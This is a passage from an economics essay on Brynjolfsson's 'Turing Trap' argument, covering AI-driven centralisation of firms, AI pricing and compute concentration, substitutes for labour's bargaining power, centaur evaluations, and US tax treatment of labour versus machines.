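The two shop stories fit the mechanism closely, since the information moved first and the decisions followed. The industry figures are weaker evidence. They mostly predate modern AI, and chains can grow for many other reasons, including private-equity firms buying up small businesses and merging them. Firms that invest heavily in information technology do grow faster, but mainly in sales and much less in headcount. That fits the mechanism poorly if you measure a firm by its staff, but it matches Brynjolfsson's fear that fewer firms will control more of the market without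 employing many more people.

Some decisions should still stay local. AI may lack data on rare situations, and people still read faces and handle objects better in many settings. Signal delay hardly matters for cafés, but a radio signal from Earth can take around 20 minutes to reach a Mars rover. Local judgement also does well in turbulent periods. Governments can block mergers, make companies share data with competitors or require a licensed human to sign off, and people may want a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical exceptions to shrink as AI improves. However, they wrote in their draft abstract that AI "shifts" the best place for control, then softened this to "can shift" in the published chapter.

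### Could AI spread power instead?

Avi Goldfarb, one of the three economists behind the Turing Transformation, wrote the published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*. He agrees that AI could centralise firms but thinks the opposite is just as possible. He points out that in a real franchise, headquarters holds a lot of the hard-to-explain knowledge, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, and the franchise manual already covers much of the local manager's job. AI could spread headquarters' knowledge to local businesses. A restaurant owner with a good model could forecast demand and manage stock in ways that once took a large company, and might then see no reason to belong to a chain.

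Brynjolfsson and Hitzig had allowed for this, but they think that large gains from coordination would still favour centralisation. In their terms, Goldfarb is saying that AI raises α. If a manager can achieve 80 percent of her marginal product alone instead of 20 percent, the threshold for λ in the two-café case rises from 1.6 to 3.4. Whether AI centralises a business then depends on whether it does more to make the manager capable alone or to make her knowledge easy to transfer and use, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

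Goldfarb also cites an experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. And he points to online marketplaces such as Amazon's, where the platform handles payments and logistics but millions of sellers run their own businesses. The marketplaces are less reassuring than he suggests, because in incomplete contracts theory, power depends on who can walk away. Amazon loses little when it drops a seller, but the seller loses her customers, so she doesn't have much power even though she makes her own decisions.

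Both sides even cite the same prediction, by OpenAI's Sam Altman, of a one-person company worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention it as a sign of centralisation, while Goldfarb says it could equally be radical decentralisation. Such a company matters to the Turing Trap argument because it has no employees. A million of them would spread power widely only if ordinary people could own one.

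### Who gets hold of AI

Finally, Goldfarb argues that AI may spread quickly and that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason to expect otherwise. The evidence since 2025 mostly supports him on this point.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research by the group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, possibly because its maker can charge extra until competitors catch up. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

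Competitors do catch up. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are close behind the best proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model matched a score the proprietary leaders had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. The true gap may be larger, because laboratories can keep their strongest models private.

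Customers are not very loyal either. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied card payments by 174 million US consumers and found that the main AI services keep only 20 to 45 percent of their paying customers from one year to the next. They conclude that competition will let consumers keep a large share of the benefit unless one company's models become much better than the others. This partly answers a question the Turing Transformation left open, which is whether AI companies could raise prices until they had taken all the gains. However, the study covers personal subscriptions, not what businesses pay.

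Ownership of the computing power that AI runs on is much more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Staying at the frontier is also getting more expensive. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Open models are free to download but cost money to run, and in a developer survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the cost of infrastructure and computing was the most common obstacle to using them.

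Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, considers the structure of the AI market unsettled and sketches four ways it could develop. In one, AI resembles crude oil: the product is much the same whoever sells it, but only giant companies can afford to produce it. Present evidence seems to fit this scenario better than either a monopoly or wide-open competition.

Cheap AI helps reduce the concentration of wealth in the Turing Trap, because customers get gains that the AI's owners might otherwise have kept. It does much less to reduce the concentration of power. If a bookkeeper's clients can rent an excellent AI bookkeeper for pennies, they no longer need her, and she loses the bargaining power that came from being able to withhold her work. She can rent the same AI, but that doesn't restore her bargaining power, and neither does competition between AI firms, however many there are.

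### Should people have to work at all?

In the conversation at Brookings, Korinek questioned whether labour was worth defending as a source of power. He suggested that full automation might make the trap unavoidable, and asked whether society should free people from labour instead of augmenting it. Economic models treat work as a burden, he said, and wages have been the main source of income for only about 250 years. In his view, people fear unemployment largely because support for the unemployed is so stingy.

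Brynjolfsson replied that many people find meaning in work, and that places where disability and welfare payments have replaced jobs have some of the highest rates of death from drugs, alcohol and suicide. This is weak evidence about Korinek's proposal, because those places lost good incomes along with the jobs. We can't learn much from them about how people would live with plenty of money and no need to work. Brynjolfsson himself was happy for people to find fulfilment in unpaid activities.

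Brynjolfsson's better answer is that an income that depends on other people's generosity is insecure, because the people who receive it cannot strike. He largely conceded the point about the long run. He expected people to stay indispensable for a few decades because there was child care, elder care, teaching and environmental work that only humans could do. After that, he said, people would need new institutions to give them bargaining power that does not come from their work. He called this "very tricky" and did not say what the institutions would be.

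### What could replace the strike?

Labour gives people an income and something they can threaten to withhold. It is also widely spread, because nearly everyone is born with some capacity to work. A replacement for labour would have to provide both the income and the leverage, and be spread as widely.

Redistribution supplies only the income. But people can keep an income without being needed for production. Retired people live on payments from others and cannot strike, yet democratic governments find pensions hard to cut because pensioners vote. The comparison makes redistribution look a bit more secure than it would be, because today's pensioners have the support of workers, who fund most pensions, expect to draw one later and can strike.

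Votes may be a better substitute, since everyone gets one however little they produce, but only if officials, soldiers and police respect election results. A ruler who wants to ignore an election needs the help of thousands of people, who can refuse. An automated army has no human soldiers who could disobey. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that once AI runs much of the economy, government and military, its goals will shape the future, and a few people may have chosen those goals. If Brynjolfsson's reasoning about indispensable people is right, it applies more strongly to soldiers and civil servants than to café managers.

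That leaves capital. In the café model, ownership gives the manager something to fall back on, so the theory suggests that people who can't sell their labour should own the machines. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention social wealth funds and universal dividends, without endorsing them. A share has a clear advantage over a benefit payment because the holder has a legal claim and doesn't need a new act of generosity every year. But a citizen couldn't run her small share of a national fund alone, as she could a café, and withdrawing it would stop nothing. Brynjolfsson and Benzell see the same difficulty with personal data, where one person's information is often a close substitute for another's, and they suggest that governments could help people to bargain collectively. Shareholders would similarly need a way to vote together on what the machines do, or whoever managed the fund would hold the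 power. They would also need courts to enforce their claims, so their power would still depend on politics.

Widely held capital with real voting rights is the most promising of these, but it would work only alongside a functioning democracy, and people have a much better chance of winning it while they can still strike. In Brynjolfsson's account of free trade, the winners were supposed to compensate the losers after collecting their gains, but by then they were powerful enough to refuse. Citizens would face the same problem if they waited until nobody needed their labour before asking for a share in the ownership of the machines.

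## What pushes AI towards replacing workers, and would the proposed remedies help?

Brynjolfsson blames three groups for pushing AI towards replacing workers: the researchers who build it, the managers who buy it and the politicians who write the tax laws. Each group finds it easier or cheaper to have AI imitate people, even if nobody wants workers gone. He proposes a different remedy for each group.

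### Why researchers copy people

A research goal should be new, useful and achievable, and finding one can be as hard as reaching it. Human abilities make convenient goals because a task people can do is possible and probably useful, so a professor can assign it to a graduate student. Brynjolfsson's essay adds that philosophers kept listing things computers would never do, such as mastering chess or translating languages, and engineers kept trying to prove them wrong. Researchers also called AI that matched people "strong" and AI that merely helped them "weak", which probably made the second kind less appealing to work on.

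Daron Acemoglu gives more commercial reasons in his July 2026 essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*. According to the summary in a Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), he blames big technology companies' habit of selling software and advertising, and markets so concentrated that newcomers struggle. He also blames an ideological attachment to superhuman machines and a low opinion of human skills among technology leaders. Better research goals might change these attitudes but would do little about what the companies sell or how concentrated their markets are.

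Brynjolfsson's remedy is to change how AI is tested. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, propose centaur evaluations, in which a person and an AI do a task together and receive a joint score. The organiser decides who takes part, what training they get, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* suggests running these tests with paid online workers, in companies that already compare software on live work, or as public competitions.

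The lab writes the score as Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is minutes of human time. It recommends measuring the score for the person alone, f(0, L); for the AI alone, f(K, 0); and for the two together, f(K, L).

An invented example shows why all three matter. A person alone fixes 50 out of 100 software faults, an AI alone fixes 60, and together they fix 80, so the person adds 20 to what the AI could do. A newer AI fixes 90 alone and 92 with the person. The team's score has gone up, but the firm would now lose only 2 fixes if the person left.

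A leaderboard based on team scores would rank the newer AI first, even though it makes the worker nearly dispensable. Ranking AIs by how much the person adds would avoid this, but it would reward developers for making an AI perform worse on its own. The lab also recommends reporting how much an extra minute of human time improves the score. This is closer to what Brynjolfsson cares about, but using it as a target would also reward developers for making the AI perform worse on its own.

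Progress has been slow. Brynjolfsson said at Brookings in November 2022 that he hoped to publish a set of augmentation metrics within about a year. The position paper appeared in 2025, and in November 2026 the lab was still preparing its own evaluations. Studies with people cost more than automated tests and are harder to repeat, and many machine-learning teams have little experience designing them.

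### When the team does worse than the AI

Adding a person to an AI system doesn't always improve the results. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that human-AI teams did worse, on average, than the better of the two partners alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and lose when the AI was better. Those experiments used older AI, but the pattern weakens the case for augmentation, because AI is now the better partner in many more tasks.

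Brynjolfsson's favourite counterexample is the call-centre assistant from Cresta. At Brookings in 2022, he said that agents using it did much better than either people or machines alone, but a machine alone was a weak competitor then. Acemoglu wrote in 2026 that radiologists and other doctors still struggle to combine their expertise with AI tools. He concludes that developers should build AI that works with people, but a hospital might decide to let the AI work alone.

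Centaur evaluations are still useful, because only a test of the person and the AI together can show when the person is making things worse. But Brynjolfsson hopes the tests will steer AI towards needing people, and a result like that could persuade firms to remove the person.

### Why firms prefer a straight swap

The simplest way for a manager to use AI is to replace a person with it and leave the rest of the business alone. She can try it on part of the work and compare the results. Redesigning the business means working out how dozens of tasks depend on each other, and makes it harder to tell what caused any improvement. Labour is also the largest cost in almost every company, and cutting it doesn't require finding new customers. Many investors like "scalable" businesses, which often means ones that can grow without hiring.

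Even directly replacing workers with AI takes effort. In *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026), the economist Raghuram Rajan cites a May 2026 government survey in which only 37 percent of US firms with at least 250 employees, and 20 percent of those with fewer than 20, used AI in any business function. He thinks firms are holding back partly because AI is hard to fit into existing work and partly because they are unsure what it will cost.

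Using AI well also takes a lot of training. Brynjolfsson estimates that for every dollar a company spends on machine learning, it may need to spend nine on intangible human capital, meaning skills and know-how. The estimate predates today's AI, so the ratio may have changed a lot.

Firms have less reason to invest in training than in software they can keep, because trained workers can leave. Suppose training costs $10,000 and makes a worker $15,000 more productive, but half of all trainees leave for competitors straight afterwards. The firm expects to gain at most $7,500, so it doesn't train anyone, even though the training is worth more than it costs. Workers often can't afford it themselves. Brynjolfsson therefore wants governments to provide training or subsidise firms that do.

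Rajan suggests a subsidy aimed directly at the problem of workers leaving. A firm that trains someone would earn a tax credit and could use a third of it for each year the worker stays employed, even at another company. The firm would then lose less if a competitor hired the worker.

Evidence suggests that training modestly improves employment. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* combines 56 randomised US studies and finds that offering someone a place in a training programme raises their chance of employment by two to three percentage points. The effect on those who attend is probably larger, because some people turn the offer down.

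Training could have a smaller effect if AI displaced many workers at once, because the trainees would compete for the same vacancies. The studies also provide little evidence on whether employer training makes existing staff harder to replace. If AI mostly replaces textbook knowledge, as Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suspect, classroom courses may teach the wrong things.

### How the United States taxes workers and machines

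Brynjolfsson complains that governments tax labour more than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains, although a 1986 reform had made the two equal. Investors also pay no tax on a gain until they sell, and if they die first, their heirs never pay tax on the gain from before the death.

These are taxes on individuals, but a firm choosing between a worker and a machine would compare the effective tax rates on labour and equipment, which take account of deductions and allowances. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated the rate on labour at 25.5 percent, or 33.5 percent including the benefits that people lose by working. They estimated the rate on equipment and software at about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax cuts.

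About half of this fall came from rules on writing off equipment. A firm normally deducts the cost of a machine from its taxable profit over several years, but a full write-off lets it deduct everything in the first year. *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (Tax Policy Center, 2025) explains that the corporate tax rate is 21 percent, down from 35 before the 2017 law. At that rate, fully writing off a $100 machine saves the firm $21 in tax in the first year. In effect, the government pays 21 percent of the cost and takes 21 percent of the earnings, so the firm's rate of return is the same as if there were no corporate tax. If the firm borrows the money, it can deduct interest too, and the tax can become a subsidy.

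The write-off had shrunk to 40 percent by the start of 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), that year's tax law restored it to 100 percent and made the 2017 cuts in individual income tax permanent. The full write-off covers property acquired after 19 January 2025, and Bloomberg Tax's *From TCJA to OBBBA* notes that it is also permanent. The law thus largely restored the gap that existed when Brynjolfsson wrote his essay and removed the expiry date.

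*How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (MIT Stone Center, 2026) gives the current US tax rates as 25.5 percent for labour and 5 percent for equipment and software. Both numbers come from the 2020 paper, so they are a reasonable guess at today's gap but not a new measurement.

Erica York of the Tax Foundation defends the write-offs because they remove a tax penalty on investment. She has a point, since firms already deduct wages immediately, and a full write-off gives machines the same treatment. The remaining tax difference between workers and machines is mostly the tax on the worker's pay. The write-off matters less to companies that rent AI by subscription, which can deduct the fee as an ordinary expense anyway, than to companies that buy the computers AI runs on.

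### Two ventures with a billion dollars each

Brynjolfsson asks the reader to imagine two ventures that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit. One employs 1,000 people and the other employs nobody. He gives no wages, so suppose that each worker earns $100,000, is single and takes the standard deduction. At 2026 federal rates, the government collects:

| Tax, in millions of dollars | 1,000 employees | No employees |
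|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax (21 percent) | 210.0 | 210.0 |
| Payroll tax (7.65 percent each from firm and worker) | 15.3 | 0 |
| Workers' income tax | 13.2 | 0 |
| Total | 238.5 | 210.0 |

The venture without employees generates $28.5 million, or 12 percent, less in tax. Brynjolfsson writes that it pays "far less", which is a bit strong for these numbers, though the gap would be wider if the other venture employed more workers per dollar of profit.

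Both owners keep $790 million after corporate tax, so the gap also gives neither a reason to prefer one venture over the other. The incentive to automate arises when a firm decides whether to use a worker or an AI for a job. Employing one of these workers costs about $107,700 including the firm's payroll tax, but the worker takes home only about $79,200. Taxes make up 26 percent of that cost, close to Acemoglu and colleagues' estimate. If an AI could do the job for $95,000, the firm would choose the AI. Without taxes on labour, it could pay the worker $90,000, and both would be better off.

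When the second venture hires nobody, the government loses the full $28.5 million only if none of the 1,000 people finds other work. If they all find equally good jobs, it loses nothing. If they find jobs at $60,000, each pays about $14,200 in tax and the government loses about half.

### Making labour cheaper to employ

Brynjolfsson would start by taxing labour and capital equally. He sees a case for going further and favouring wages, because secure work also benefits families and towns. One way is to expand the earned income tax credit, which tops up the pay of low earners. That would help poorer workers, but many young graduates in jobs exposed to AI would earn too much to qualify.

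At Brookings he also suggested a value added tax, which a firm pays on its sales minus what it buys from other firms. That amount includes both wages and profits, so the tax treats them alike. However, firms can usually deduct equipment immediately under a value added tax, as they can under the 2025 law. The tax would therefore help workers mainly if it replaced existing taxes on their pay.

With broad incentives like these, officials don't have to judge each technology. Brynjolfsson compares the incentives to a carbon tax, which encourages clean energy without requiring a particular kind.

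The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, doubts that anyone can steer AI towards helping workers, given how badly experts predicted its effect on radiologists. He also asks who would do the steering. Making labour cheaper to employ partly answers him, because firms would have more reason to keep whatever arrangements turn out to use people well, and nobody would have to predict those arrangements.

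In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the best tax rates would be 18 percent on labour and 27 percent on capital, and adopting them would raise employment by 4 percent. The MIT Stone Center reports from the same paper that the cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost the government over $162,000 per job created, while cutting labour taxes instead would have cost less than $46,000 per job.

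### The case against taxing capital more

Economists have a classic argument for taxing capital lightly. In the 1980s Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd separately showed that, under certain assumptions, the best long-run tax on capital is zero, because the effect of such a tax compounds. If savings earn 5 percent a year and the government takes a fifth of that, the tax leaves savers with 1 percent less after one year and 25 percent less after thirty. People then save less, so firms have fewer machines and wages are lower.

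Acemoglu and colleagues get a different answer partly because they assume that the government must balance its budget every year, while Chamley and Judd let it build up assets and draw on them later. The balanced-budget assumption is closer to how governments behave, but the best tax rates also depend on how strongly savers respond to changes in their after-tax returns. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that if savers keep 1 percent more of their returns, the supply of capital rises by 0.65 percent. In a comment published with their paper, the economist Eric Zwick cites a study that put the response between 6 and 14 percent, which would call for much lower taxes on capital.

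Zwick also points out that in studies of earlier write-offs, firms that bought more equipment because of them paid more in total wages, and local employment stayed the same or grew. In one study, skilled employment rose and unskilled employment fell. These findings give little support to the idea that the write-offs mainly replaced workers, though AI may have different effects from earlier equipment.

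Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that a general tax on capital is the best tool if governments can't adopt the ideal rates. Such a tax would fall on machines that are far better than people at a task, and those machines can raise the value of workers who do other tasks. The economists would rather discourage "so-so automation", which replaces workers but saves hardly any money. In their model, if the government taxes automation at about 10 percent, a firm automates a task only if doing so cuts its cost by more than that, and employment rises by 1.1 percent. Employment rises by 1.6 percent if the government raises the automation tax to 13 percent and slightly lowers the general tax on capital.

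So-so machines would be hard to identify. Lawrence Katz, another economist who commented on the paper, doubts that tax officials could tell which tasks each investment affects, and expects firms to relabel their purchases. Zwick predicts that this would create plenty of work for accountants. Katz adds that automation can save jobs in industries that face foreign competition, and that a driverless lorry which looks so-so today might make transport cheap enough to create new markets. He thinks wage subsidies and training for workers at risk may be more practical.

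Other critics reject higher taxes on automation altogether. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers* objects that the argument about self-checkout machines leaves out the other work cashiers can do once they're freed from the tills. ITIF (2020), a technology think tank, argued that higher taxes on machinery would significantly slow wage growth. Cashiers do gain if they can move to better jobs, but young people's employment has fallen in jobs exposed to AI, which is a reason not to assume they can.

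Rajan proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and companies often pay for. It would be easier to administer than a tax on so-so automation because nobody would have to judge each task. The government would still need a way to track payments to foreign suppliers, and the tax would treat AI that assists a doctor the same as AI that replaces one. Rajan would start with a low rate to avoid holding back useful AI.

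### If AI becomes very cheap

Taxes of this size affect a firm's choice only when a worker and an AI cost nearly the same. In the earlier example, removing the taxes on labour would save the job from an AI that costs $95,000 a year. But the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of doing the whole job fell that fast, a year later the AI would cost about $7,300 annually, and a 10 percent tax would add only $730. Practical costs may fall more slowly, especially for robots, but tax reform looks much better at preventing automation that barely saves money than at keeping people indispensable.

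In his July 2026 essay, Acemoglu wants governments to equalise taxes on labour and capital, and also to subsidise demonstration projects, tax digital advertising to weaken monopolies, and set up markets for high-quality data from experts. These measures are meant to change the kinds of AI that developers build as well as the kinds that businesses buy. One of his examples of useful AI is a tool that predicts what pupils will find difficult, so that their teacher can help.

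Demonstration projects would require officials to make the judgements about particular technologies that Brynjolfsson wants them to avoid. But a few subsidised trials are much less risky than regulating every product, and they could show firms how to redesign work around people. The data markets are harder to assess. They would pay experts for knowledge that companies can now often collect for free, but a company would need an expert less once it had bought that knowledge.
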